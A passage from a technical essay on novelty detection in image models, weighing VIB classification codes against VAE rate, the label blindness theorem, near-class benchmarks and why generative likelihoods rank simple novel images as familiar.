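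So which method does better overall depends on which tests one considers important. The noise tests are the easiest to dismiss, since few customers upload static and much simpler checks would catch it. Without those four tests, the VIB leads by 85.4% to 79.6%. But one could equally object to the flips, which aren't novel at all under the stricter semantic definition. A handwritten 0 or 8 looks much the same after either flip, and Choi and colleagues were not surprised by low scores on mirrored clothing, since many trousers and dresses are symmetrical. Without the flips but with the noise, the VAE leads by 96.1% to 90.3%.

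The two results that count most against the claim come from tests on other datasets, not on noise or flips. When the models were trained on clothing, the VIB's classification code beat the VAE's generative code by 11.1 points at detecting Omniglot characters and by 7.0 points at detecting MNIST digits. The MNIST test matches the shop's problem, where a model trained on clothing receives a digit from a customer. In the reverse test, with models trained on digits and clothing as the novelty, the VAE was perfect and the VIB scored 85.0%. A general advantage for generative codes should not depend on which of the two datasets the models were trained on.

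The authors' sentence about latent codes follows their remark that their own methods beat the VIB "on most OoD tasks". That remark covers more than the VAE's rate. Their main method, WAIC, trains five generative models and lowers an input's average log-likelihood by the amount that the five disagree about it:

$$\text{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

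WAIC uses the likelihood of the image, so its successes don't show which latent code is more useful. Only the VAE-rate column is relevant to that question, and "most" in that column means eight out of fourteen.

### A column of scores that appears twice

The VAE's numbers may also be unreliable. In a supplement, Choi and colleagues report a detector based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. The detector uses several discriminators and scores an input by how much they disagree. It has no encoder and no rate, yet all seven of its scores for Fashion-MNIST and five of its seven for MNIST are identical to those of the VAE's rate in the table above.

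Four of these twelve matches are scores of 100%, which two good detectors could easily share. The other eight include 83.2, 87.1 and 58.6, and two unrelated methods would be very unlikely to agree on all of them. The most likely explanation is a copying error in one of the two tables. The caption in the supplement defines "Rate", but its table has no such column, so perhaps rate scores were put there under the wrong heading. If the error is in the main table instead, the real VAE scores for Fashion-MNIST are unknown, and half of the comparison can't be made.

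### Tests that the comparison left out

There is no paired result for colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues replaced the VAE with Glow, a normalising flow over the images themselves. It gives each image a single code, not a distribution over codes, so it has no rate. They did train a VIB on CIFAR-10, for 26 passes through the data, and it reached a classification accuracy of 75.7%, but it had no VAE to compete with. All the evidence for the claim therefore comes from 28×28 greyscale thumbnails. (Glow's own trouble with novel images concerns its likelihoods, which are a separate matter from the rate.)

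There is no VIB result for adversarial inputs either. These were images altered slightly, following the gradient, so that the VAE would assign them a high likelihood. The VAE's rate still detected them. According to the authors, the alteration mostly reduces the distortion, the larger part of the VAE's loss, and leaves the rate high. This is useful, but the test doesn't show whether a VIB's rate would have caught comparable attacks.

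The comparison also treats the VIB's rate as the representative of all classification codes. The ordinary classifier of 2018, with temperature scaling, suggests that this was a weak choice. Its AUROCs on the four Fashion-MNIST tests that the two papers share can stand next to the VAE's:

| Novel images | Ordinary classifier at temperature 100 (2018) | VAE rate (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.2 | 99.0 |
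| MNIST digits | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Mirrored clothing | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| Upside-down clothing | 92.1 | 58.6 |

The classifier does better on all four, though only barely on noise. This is not a controlled test, because the figures come from separate experiments and the classifier's score uses its outputs rather than a density over its codes. The comparison does show that a network trained only on labels could match the VAE's rate where the VAE did best.

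### Differences other than the objective

To attribute a difference in AUROC to the objective, one would want two models that are otherwise the same. Choi and colleagues took the VIB from the 2018 study with almost all of its settings, and built the VAE from example code in TensorFlow Probability, a software library. As a result, the two models differ in several respects:

| | VIB | VAE |
|---|---|---|
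| Encoder | Small residual network | Five convolutional layers |
| Code marginal | Mixture of 200 Gaussians | Normalising flow with six learned stages |
| Decoder | Mixture of five simple classifiers | Six deconvolutional layers and one convolutional layer |
| Training target | Label | Image |

Only the last row, and the part of the decoder that it makes unavoidable, belongs to the question.

Neither network trained on anything like random noise, so the code a noise image receives may depend largely on the encoder's architecture. A residual network and a plain stack of convolutions could respond quite differently to noise even if both had trained on labels. Four of the VAE's eight wins are on noise, so the difference in architecture alone could explain half of them.

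Code size is another possible explanation. The VIB's code had three dimensions, and the experiment didn't match the VAE's code to that size. The rate adds up contributions from all dimensions, so a larger code gives a novel image more ways to look unusual. A classifier's code doesn't have to be that small, since the first VIB used 256 dimensions on MNIST. Three dimensions were chosen in 2018 to show how few resources a VIB could need, so any information lost because the code was small shouldn't be attributed to the classification objective.

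The code marginal looks less worrying, at least for the VAE, because replacing its flow with the simpler mixture that came with the example code made no significant difference to performance. However, the VIB was not tested with the VAE's flow.

The weight $\beta$ is harder to judge. Using the same $\beta$ for both models would not have made the comparison fair, because their prediction losses differ so much in size. A fair comparison would tune $\beta$ for each model by the same rule, or report the AUROC over a range of $\beta$ values. The comparison includes only one VIB per training set, and Alemi and colleagues do not report the $\beta$ of the model it copies.

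Finally, Choi and colleagues removed the VIB's location-aware inputs. Their VAE had no special inputs, so this made the models more alike, but it also means that the VIB in the comparison is not the detector that did well in 2018. Four Fashion-MNIST tests appear in both papers:

| Novel images | VIB rate with location-aware inputs (2018) | VIB rate without them (2019) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
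| Uniform noise | 97.6 | 79.6 | −18.0 |
| MNIST digits | 92.7 | 94.1 | +1.4 |
| Mirrored clothing | 68.7 | 66.7 | −2.0 |
| Upside-down clothing | 89.7 | 90.2 | +0.5 |

The table doesn't prove that removing the inputs made the detection of noise worse, because the two models come from different training runs and, for the reason given above, a score on noise could vary a lot between runs. The scores on flips also hardly changed, which is odd because flips are entirely about location. Several runs with the inputs and several without would show whether removing them caused the drop. In any case, the effect on the comparison is small. With 97.6% in place of 79.6%, the VIB's mean would rise to 86.9%, and the VAE would still score higher on noise, with 99.0%.

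### Which beta and which version of the paper

Choi and colleagues also don't state which $\beta$ they used for the VAE models scored on Fashion-MNIST. In the latest version of the paper, from May 2019, they describe retraining with $\beta = 0.1$ to fix a detection failure, but they don't say whether the main table uses the standard models or the retrained ones.

In the paper's first version, WAIC had an AUROC of only 14.2% when the models had trained on Fashion-MNIST and the novel images were MNIST digits, so it usually ranked digits as more familiar than clothing. In the latest version, the same test gives 76.6%. Something about the VAEs or their training must have changed between versions, and a switch to $\beta = 0.1$ would fit. But this is an inference from a different score, and other changes could have had the same effect.

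How to read the VAE column depends on which $\beta$ was used. With $\beta = 1$, the VAE was trained on the ordinary generative objective. With $\beta = 0.1$, each nat of rate was penalized a tenth as much, and the loss was no longer the usual bound on the likelihood. That model would also have been chosen after a detector failed on novel images, while the VIB got no such second attempt. The VIB's better result on digits would then be even more striking.

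### Later tests of the VIB rate

No later study seems to have repeated the direct comparison, which is a little surprising because a VIB and a β-VAE can share everything except the decoder and its target. Later work on the VIB's rate compares classifiers with other classifiers.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, starts from nearly the opposite idea to Choi and colleagues'. He suggests that networks are bad at detecting novel inputs, among other failings, because they keep too much information about the training data. His ideal code holds exactly the information that the input and the label share:

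$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z).$$

To get near it, his objective penalises only the superfluous information and rewards the predictive part:

$$\min_Z \; I(X;Z \mid Y) - \gamma I(Y;Z).$$

Fischer's version replaces the single code marginal $m(z)$ with a separate distribution $b(z \mid y)$ for each class. The VIB's rate compares an image's code with all training codes, so it penalizes even the information that identifies the class. Fischer's version compares a sneaker's code only with the codes of other sneakers, and so measures the information that the label doesn't need. With ten equally common classes, identifying the class takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. A code that holds 10 bits about the image and always identifies the class would therefore have $10 - 3.32 = 6.68$ superfluous bits, and the objective pushes that number towards zero.

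Fischer reports that his models detect novel inputs at least as well as models that keep more or less information than the ideal amount. If that holds generally, discarding information the label doesn't need doesn't handicap a detector. However, he says the ideal doesn't directly apply to detection, which depends on particular modelling choices. He compares his models with ordinary classifiers and VIBs but not with a VAE. His results therefore show that one can improve on a VIB within the classification objective, but not how the improved model would compare with a generative code.

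A more recent paper, *VNDUQE* (Gondkar, Radha and Deng, 2026), tests the VIB on a harder kind of novelty. It trains VIBs on MNIST with some digits held out, then uses those digits as novel inputs. A model might learn every digit but 8, for instance, then have to detect 8s as new. The handwriting style stays the same, so the detector can't rely on thin strokes or a black background. Gondkar and colleagues work on nondestructive evaluation, the inspection of materials without damaging them, where a detector could select cases for computationally intensive simulation.

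Each image got two scores, its rate and its prediction entropy, the same pair as in 2018. The rate detected noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but the entropy was better at detecting new digits, with an AUROC of 94.7%. Using both in parallel gave an average of 95.3% over all the tests, compared with 85.0% for the usual baseline, the classifier's highest class probability. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, the combination caught 92% of the novel ones, and the baseline caught 60.1%.

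In 2018, the rate beat the entropy on every novel test set, and the reversal here probably comes from the kind of novelty. A digit looks nothing like a garment, so its code can easily land where no clothing codes fall. An 8 shares most of its shape with a 3 or a 9, so its code may well land between theirs, close enough to familiar codes to keep the rate moderate but near a class boundary, where the classifier is less certain. This is a conjecture, and MNIST is a very easy dataset. But if the explanation is right, a comparison that uses only the rate underestimates classification codes on new classes that resemble old ones. None of the fourteen tests from 2019 included such a class.

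## What information does each objective keep, and what does it discard?

A classifier needs to keep only the information that predicts the label. The theoretical case for generative codes is based on the other information, which a classifier may discard. But a generative code of limited size must also discard some information, and a 2025 theorem shows that training without labels can discard exactly the information that defines the classes.

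### Classifiers that ignore most of the image

Choi and colleagues use a one-pixel task to show that a classification code can discard the information needed to detect unfamiliar images. Suppose that the first pixel is black in every image of one class and white in every image of the other, and that the two classes are equally common. A code that copies this pixel carries one bit, which is all the information about the label. If the network then receives random static in which the first pixel is black half the time, the resulting codes have exactly the same distribution as those of familiar images, so every detector that uses only the code has an AUROC of 50%.

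The example shows what a network may discard, but real networks may discard much less. Cross-entropy alone neither rewards nor penalizes keeping the other pixels. In a VIB, the rate term does penalize keeping them, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. Choi and colleagues also contrast the classifier with a density model of the whole image. A VAE's latent code compresses the image too, so it is not such a model. Their argument therefore favours generative codes only if a VAE's compression loses less of what a detector needs than a classifier's does.

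Classifiers trained on real images can lose information in a similar way. Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps novel inputs onto the codes of familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects it with neural collapse, a geometry that classifiers approach as training converges. The codes of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for $C$ classes form a regular figure (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four) that occupies $C-1$ dimensions. With ten classes and a 512-dimensional code, the codes of training images vary in nine directions and are constant in the other 503. This is ideal for classification but very bad for detection if an unfamiliar kind of image would have differed in the constant directions.

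Directions along which familiar codes stay constant can help reveal a novel image, because even a small shift along one of them would stand out. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Liu and Qin that uses departures from the collapsed geometry as a sign of novelty. Detection suffers when the encoder no longer responds at all to what makes an image novel, so the image's code doesn't shift.

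### Why a detector cannot recover lost information

Let $N$ be 1 for a novel input and 0 for a familiar one. The encoder sees only the input $x$, so once we know $x$, the code adds nothing about its source, and $I(N;Z \mid X) = 0$. We can split the information that $x$ and $z$ jointly carry about $N$ in two ways:

$$I(N;X,Z) = I(N;X) + I(N;Z \mid X) = I(N;Z) + I(N;X \mid Z).$$

Setting the zero term aside and rearranging gives the data-processing inequality:

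$$I(N;Z) = I(N;X) - I(N;X \mid Z) \;\le\; I(N;X).$$

The code contains at most as much information about novelty as the image does, and the encoder discards the difference, $I(N;X \mid Z)$. The best AUROC achievable from codes is likewise no higher than the best achievable from images, because any detector that works on codes can also be used on images by encoding them first.

This limit applies to a VAE as much as to a VIB. Choi and colleagues in effect assume that the shortfall is usually smaller for the VAE, because reconstruction uses more of the image than classification does. That assumption is reasonable for a feature such as the thickness of pen strokes, which affects many pixels and may have little to do with the label. It is less convincing for small details, which a VAE can also discard with little effect on reconstruction error.

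### A higher ceiling does not guarantee a higher score

A small example shows how much an extra piece of information can help. Familiar objects have shape 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the shape is the label. Each familiar object is red with probability 95% and blue otherwise, independently of its shape. Novel objects have the same two shapes with equal probability, but they are all blue.

If the code is a fixed function of the object and takes only a few values, its rate is simply $-\log_2 m(z)$, where $m$ is the code marginal. A code that holds only the shape gives every object a rate of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit, so it detects the blue objects at chance. A code that holds both shape and colour, with a marginal that matches the training data, gives

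$$R(\text{red}) = -\log_2(0.5 \times 0.95) = 1.07 \text{ bits}, \qquad R(\text{blue}) = -\log_2(0.5 \times 0.05) = 5.32 \text{ bits}.$$

A novel object then outranks every familiar red object and ties with every familiar blue one, for an AUROC of $0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 97.5\%$. No detector could do better, even one given the original objects, because 5% of familiar objects are also blue. Keeping the colour raises the average rate from 1 bit to 1.29 bits, and a classifier trained to compress would discard the colour to save those 0.29 bits.

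The extra information raises the ceiling on detection, and whether a detector reaches the ceiling depends on the rest of its design. Suppose we keep the code that holds both features but use a marginal that gives all four combinations equal probability:

| Code | Marginal | Rate, red (bits) | Rate, blue (bits) | AUROC for blue objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | matches the data | 1 | 1 | 50% |
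| Shape and colour | matches the data | 1.07 | 5.32 | 97.5% |
| Shape and colour | uniform | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The last two codes are identical, but the rate is useless with the uniform marginal. Even a perfect marginal doesn't help against every source of novel objects. If the novel objects are all red with shape 0, each has a rate of 1.07 bits, the lowest possible, and the AUROC is 47.5%. A detector designed for this source could reach 76% with the same code.

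Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a more general version of this gap. They consider familiar and novel distributions that don't overlap, so a perfect rule for separating them exists. Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm trained only on familiar examples is guaranteed to get close to that rule, however many examples it has, because too many possible novel distributions are consistent with any finite sample.

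Learning becomes possible if a known distance $\tau$ separates the two distributions. The detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest, and with enough examples its error approaches zero. A latent code should therefore place novel inputs far from familiar ones. Mutual information doesn't measure that distance, because an invertible function can move the novel codes from far away to right beside the familiar ones without changing the mutual information.

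Balachandran's experiments show the same gap beyond the Macintosh newsgroup. Across 19 test settings with three network architectures and seven datasets, his supervised reader scored between 87% and 100%, and no ordinary detector matched it. When the novel class was scientific documents, for instance, the reader scored 95.9% and the best ordinary detector scored 86.2%.

### A reconstruction code can miss a new class

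One can just as easily build an example where the generative code fails. Each image has 100 pixels. The shape, which is equally often a circle or a square, determines 10 of them, and a background in one of 16 equally common colours fills the other 90. The code can hold 4 bits, and the distortion is the number of wrong pixels.

If the 4-bit code stores the background, the decoder has to guess the shape. It is wrong half the time, which gives an average of 5 errors per image. If one bit stores the shape instead, only three bits remain for the 16 backgrounds, so each pair of backgrounds has to share a code. The decoder then picks the wrong background half the time, and the average rises to 45 errors. The reconstruction objective therefore favours a code that stores only the background. With this code, a triangle on one of the usual backgrounds gets the same code as a circle or a square on that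 background. The rate is 4 bits for every image, so the AUROC is 50%.

A classifier trained on the same images has to keep the shape, so it might detect the triangle. If its code has only two values, one for circles and one for squares, the triangle must get one of those values. If the code records something like the number of corners, the training images fall at 0 and 4 and the triangle at 3, where a density model would assign it low probability. Both codes classify the training images perfectly, so the classification objective scores both equally unless an added term penalises the code's complexity.

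Neither objective requires the code to record something that never varies in training. If every training object is red, a VAE's decoder can learn to make every object red, and the code can leave out colour without increasing distortion. The VAE would then reconstruct a blue object badly, but the object could still have an ordinary rate.

### The label blindness theorem

Yang, Yu and Desell prove a theorem about this kind of failure in networks that train without labels. These networks train on a surrogate task, such as reconstructing an image or predicting how far it has been rotated. In the theorem, the input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the answer to the surrogate task, $y_1$, depends only on $x_1$. In photographs of faces, $x_1$ might be the person's identity and $x_2$ the facial expression, and a detector might need to flag expressions that were absent from training.

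The theorem assumes that the code is sufficient for the surrogate task, which means that it keeps everything the image reveals about $y_1$, and that among sufficient codes it minimises the bottleneck loss

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;Y_1).$$

(Here $\beta$ is on the prediction term.) The conclusion is that $I(X_2;Z) = 0$. The code contains no information about the expression.

The proof compares the losses of different sufficient codes. Every sufficient code carries the same information about the surrogate task, $I(Z;Y_1) = H(Y_1)$, so the second term of the loss is a constant and only $I(X;Z)$ matters. The chain rule splits it:

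$$I(X;Z) = I(X_1;Z) + I(X_2;Z \mid X_1).$$

Since $y_1$ is a function of $x_1$, the first term is at least $H(Y_1)$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, knowing $x_1$ can't reduce the information between $z$ and $x_2$, and the second term is at least $I(X_2;Z)$. Together,

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; H(Y_1) + I(X_2;Z).$$

A code that equals $y_1$ is sufficient and has $I(X;Z) = H(Y_1)$, so a code that also holds information about $x_2$ has a higher loss and can't be optimal. Each bit about the expression adds at least one bit to $I(X;Z)$ and doesn't help with the surrogate task. Yang, Yu and Desell give a longer proof that assumes a deterministic code, which would exclude VAEs and VIBs. The inequality above doesn't need that assumption, so the result also holds for stochastic encoders.

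A second result shows that training on only some of the expressions doesn't help the detector if expression and identity are independent. Selecting images by expression then leaves the distribution of identities unchanged, so the surrogate task and its optimal code are also unchanged. Familiar and novel expressions therefore produce identical distributions of codes, and the AUROC of any score is 50%.

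Exact independence is rare, so Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality to cover codes that hold a little of the relevant information. For a detector that faces equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs, the inequality relates the error rate $e$ to the information the code holds about novelty:

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\ge\; 1 - I(N;Z).$$

With 0.1 bits of information about novelty, the detector errs at least 32% of the time. An error rate of 5% requires at least 0.71 bits. A code that contains little information about the relevant feature therefore can't support a reliable detector, whatever density model is used.

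### The same theorem applied to classifiers

The proof doesn't require the surrogate task to be unlabelled. If $y_1$ is the class label, the theorem describes a classifier that discards every feature independent of the class. In the shape and colour example, the label is the shape, so the optimal code drops the colour. The first-pixel classifier is a special case of this. Label blindness is therefore an argument against any single narrow objective, and it doesn't show that labels are better.

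*Domain Feature Collapse*, by some of the same researchers, analyzes the corresponding case for classifiers. It considers training sets from a single domain, such as chest X-rays, in which all classes share a setting or style. Knowing that an image is an X-ray helps a detector but doesn't help a classifier diagnose disease, so a classifier under full compression discards that information. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images.

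Their results also suggest that the collapse is far from complete. If the codes held no information about the domain, the FPR@95 would be 95%. A ResNet-50 adapted to single-domain datasets averaged 38.9% on images from other domains, better than its 61.8% on new classes from the same domain. That network was pretrained on ImageNet, but one trained from scratch, with a loss that pulls together codes of the same class, still reached 32.9% on other domains. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

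Information measured over the training data can also predict this kind of failure poorly. A feature that never varies in training has zero mutual information with every code, even an exact copy of the image, so we can't predict from this zero how the encoder will respond when the feature changes. For instance, all the training images in Fashion-MNIST are upright, but the VIB's rate still detected upside-down clothing well in 2019.

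The independence assumption matters just as much for generative codes. Expression may be nearly independent of identity, but a garment's class is closely related to its outline, which a VAE has to store to reconstruct the image. Its code will therefore carry a good deal of information about the class, even though the VAE is trained without labels.

The theorem doesn't apply to a code that loses nothing. If the task is to reproduce the image exactly, then $x_1$ is the whole image and nothing remains to be $x_2$. Yang, Yu and Desell accept this exception. An ordinary VAE, however, is far from lossless. The one that Brekelmans and colleagues trained on MNIST had more than twice as much distortion as rate, so its code left out much of what was in the images. The theorem doesn't apply to such a VAE either, because its code isn't sufficient for reproducing the image. The 4-bit example is a better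 guide to its behaviour. In that example, what the code lost depended on the distortion measure, and a measure that counted errors in the shape more heavily would have produced a different code.

### The Adjacent OOD test

Most benchmarks can't reveal label blindness, because their novel images come from a different dataset and differ in many ways unrelated to the label. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), even the hand-checked novelty sets for ImageNet include images from outside ImageNet's own collection process, and a detector may exploit the resulting shift in appearance. Yang, Yu and Desell's Adjacent OOD benchmark therefore takes both the familiar and the novel images from one dataset. It holds out a random 25% of the classes as novel, uses the rest for training, and repeats this for three random splits.

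They argue that nearly every deployed system faces such inputs. A finite sample can always miss a class, and a dataset of today's diseases can't contain future ones, which may look much like existing diseases on a scan.

They used three datasets: seven facial expressions, 196 kinds of car that differ in make, model or year, and 101 kinds of food. The classifier's detection score was its highest class probability. Two sets of encoders trained without labels. SimCLR is a contrastive method, in which the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image and to keep copies of different images apart. The other encoders learned to predict an image's rotation. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

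| Training | Detection score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | softmax confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR | Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| SimCLR | distance to a near neighbour | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation prediction | Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion inpainting | perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion inpainting | squared pixel error | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |

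The classifier has the highest score on every dataset, and most of the other scores are close to chance. On faces, Yang, Yu and Desell also mapped which parts of an image most affected the SimCLR code. The eyebrows and mouth had little effect, as one would expect if the network had learned to tell people apart.

But the classifier isn't reliable either. Its FPR@95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, compared with 95% for guessing. This is consistent with the triangle example, in which a code that separated the known classes didn't have to separate a new one.

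Diffusion inpainting is the entry most relevant to generative models. The detector hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, has a diffusion model fill them in ten times and measures how much the results differ from the original. A model trained on happy and angry faces can presumably fill in a surprised one about as well, which would explain scores of 52% to 55%. Yang, Yu and Desell treat the method as representative of generative detectors. However, it compares pixels and has no latent code, so its failure doesn't show that a density model over a VAE's codes would also fail.

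The comparison also changes the score along with the objective, because the classifier used its output probabilities and the contrastive encoders used distances between codes. Scoring the classifier by distances between its own codes would have separated the two effects. Balachandran also cites concurrent work by Ascarate and colleagues, who found that tests that split classes into familiar and novel become ill-posed when the novel class overlaps the familiar ones in code space, and that scores can then collapse or even invert. Two model years of the same car may overlap in this way, in which case a low AUROC would reflect the choice of classes as well as the encoder.

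When the classes looked less alike, the encoders trained without labels did much better:

| Test | Classifier, softmax confidence | Best SimCLR score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a quarter of the classes novel | 85.3 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, a quarter of the classes novel | 78.3 | 70.2 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The classifier still leads in AUROC, although on CIFAR-10 the results varied by 6 to 8 points between splits, and SimCLR had the lower FPR@95, 69.1% against 73.0%. With faces, cars or food as the familiar images and CIFAR photographs as the novel ones, SimCLR scored between 98.1% and 99.8%. Yang, Yu and Desell give no result for the classifier on these far tests. After training on faces, SimCLR with the near-neighbour score detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.7% but new facial expressions with only 52.0%, so its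 codes contained plenty of information but almost none about expressions.

Whether label blindness matters depends on the use. Yang, Yu and Desell consider it acceptable when a detector only has to find disease of any kind, because mistaking a new disease for a known one then makes no difference. They also see little risk where the set of classes is closed, as with Second World War aircraft.

### When labels help most

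The label blindness theorem describes an extreme case. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) study how much labels improve a code in less extreme conditions. They represent the training images, along with cropped, blurred or recoloured copies, as points in a network. Without labels, two points are strongly connected if they are likely to be copies of the same photograph. Labels add connections between different photographs of the same class. Each point's code comes from the main patterns in these connections, which a certain contrastive loss also learns. A novel image's code reflects how strongly it connects to each familiar image.

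Du and colleagues measure detection by the error of a linear classifier that separates familiar codes from novel ones. They derive a lower bound on the improvement from labels, whose main factor, in simplified form, is at least

$$\left[1 + \|A_{\text{OI}}\|^2\left(2N^2 - \|A\|^2\right)\right]\|q\|^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of familiar points, $A$ holds the connections among them formed without labels, and $A_{\text{OI}}$ holds the connections between novel and familiar points. For each class, $q$ measures how likely an altered copy of a labelled image is to match a given familiar image. The bound is large when novel inputs resemble familiar ones, and the familiar images have sparse connections formed without labels but strong connections to labelled images from different classes.

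Labels help detect near novelty, meaning a new class that resembles the familiar ones. If the familiar classes are two breeds of cat, Ragdoll and Sphynx, then without labels the latent codes of a third breed, the Scottish Fold, fall among theirs. Labels train the network to represent the features that distinguish breeds. A dog, an example of far novelty, is easy to separate even without labels. In a simulation with three familiar classes, labels reduced the error from 0.09 to 0 for near novelty, while for far novelty it was 0 with or without labels.

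Du and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without labels. In one experiment, they trained the linear classifier on three quarters of the novel dataset it later had to detect, so the result approximates the upper limit of detection performance. For near novelty (CIFAR-10), labels raised the AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%. For photographs of house numbers, a far dataset, both codes scored above 99.9%.

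In the second experiment, the linear classifier was trained on 300,000 unrelated images and then tested on novel datasets it had not seen. Labels now added 12.3 points for near novelty and 6.1 for far novelty. Even with labels, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 67.7%, more than 20 points below the 89.0% in the first experiment. The amount of information a detector had about the novel inputs thus mattered more here than the labels did.

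A weak point of the theory is that its formula bounds the difference between two upper limits on the error, and those limits may not be equally close to the real errors. Still, the experiments agree with the theory's main prediction. They also fit the Adjacent OOD results, where codes learned without labels failed mostly on new classes that closely resembled the old ones.

The results bear only indirectly on the choice between a VAE and a classifier. Du and colleagues compare two contrastive codes, and the one with labels adds label connections to the unlabelled loss. Their study is evidence for adding labels to an unlabelled objective, particularly when the expected novel inputs are close to the training classes. It doesn't test a code learned from labels alone or one learned by reconstruction.

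## Why can the VAE rate miss novel inputs?

A novel image can get an ordinary rate even when the VAE's code records what makes it novel. The rate compares the code with a single reference distribution, and the code comes from an encoder trained only on familiar images. Either the comparison or the encoder can hide the difference between novel and familiar images. Researchers first noticed a related failure in the likelihoods of generative models, and most later VAE scores began as attempts to fix it.

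### Novel images with high likelihoods

Choi and colleagues trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the novel images. The likelihood had an AUROC of 7.5%, which means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number had the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten. The same score detected random noise perfectly and reached 93.8% on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size, so Glow wasn't a poor detector in general.

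Image complexity explains part of this. For any source of images $s$, the average number of bits that a model needs per image is

$$\mathbb{E}_s[-\log_2 p_\theta(x)] = H(s) + D_{\text{KL}}(s \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

*Resultant* (Li, Wang et al., 2024) bases its analysis on this split. The KL term measures how badly the model fits the source, which is the information a detector needs. The entropy $H(s)$ depends only on the source. It is low when the source produces simple images that resemble each other, and these images can have high likelihoods even if the model fits the source badly.

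Suppose the familiar images are 1,024 equally common patterns. A model spreads 63/64 of its probability evenly over them and gives the remaining 1/64 to a blank image, which never occurred in training. Each familiar pattern then takes 10.02 bits to encode, only 0.02 more than under a perfect model, while the blank image takes 6 bits. The model fits the training data almost perfectly, yet it assigns the blank image a higher likelihood than every familiar one, so using likelihood to detect the blank image as novel gives an AUROC of 0%.

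Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, measured the effect in models trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are in bits per colour value, and lower numbers mean higher likelihoods:

| Images | Glow | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 4.05 | 4.12 |
| House numbers | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| Constant images | 0.76 | 2.49 |
| Random noise | 9.38 | 5.98 |

Both models rank the four sets by complexity and assign constant images the highest likelihood. Over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap between photographs and house numbers is about 4,300 bits for Glow and about 1,500 bits for the VAE. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's range is narrower because its small code leaves out some of the image. The narrower range also makes VAEs harder to fix, because several corrections designed for flows rely on large gaps.

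### Typicality

Even an exact likelihood can be misleading, because a distribution may almost never produce samples near its point of highest density. A standard Gaussian with 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but a random draw has a squared length of about 784, so nearly all draws lie at a distance of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the origin, give or take 2. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so it is about $784/2 = 392$ nats higher at the origin than at a typical draw. A detector that flags only low densities will therefore never flag the origin. A typicality test checks whether an input lies where draws usually fall, so it has to flag densities that are too high as well as too low.

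The evidence that typicality explains the Glow result is mixed. Choi and colleagues scored images by their distance from the shell on which Glow's codes should lie. This raised the AUROC from 7.5% to 74.4% on house numbers but lowered it from 75.6% to 22.9% on photographs of celebrities' faces. Even the codes of the CIFAR-10 images weren't on the shell. The shell's radius should be 55.4 for 3,072 dimensions, but the average radii of the three datasets' codes ranged from 42 to 54.

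Their ensemble score, WAIC, also peaks at the origin in a Gaussian example, so it should have failed on house numbers, yet it detected all of them. They present this as a puzzle. Li, Wang and colleagues mention later work that rejects the typicality explanation and attributes the problem to errors in the models' density estimates. They regard the matter as unresolved.

For VAEs, a two-sided test on the likelihood has not helped much. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored each image by how far its log-likelihood was from the training average, in either direction. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the novelty, the AUROC was 48.2%, compared with 55.7% for the plain likelihood. (The test's inventors designed it mainly for batches of images, so single images may be an unfair trial.)

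### Rate against distortion

A VAE's bound on the likelihood has two parts, the distortion $D(x)$ and the rate $R(x)$, and one can be unusually high for an image when the other is not. The distortion is usually much larger because it adds up an error for every pixel. In early experiments, Choi and colleagues found that the likelihood from a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST was poor at detecting all their novel datasets, although the same architecture worked well after training on MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST VAE reconstructed clothing properly and turned digits into barely recognisable shapes, but the distortions of the two datasets were about the same.

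The rate may miss novel inputs because of the images' colours. If the loss treats a pixel's brightness as a probability, a mid-grey pixel adds at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats to the distortion even when the decoder reproduces it exactly, while a correct black pixel adds nothing. A garment with 300 mid-grey pixels therefore has a distortion of 208 nats when reconstructed perfectly. A digit with 100 white pixels has a distortion of 212 nats if the decoder gives each of them only a 12% probability of being white. The two distortions differ by only 2%, even though the digit's reconstruction is far worse.

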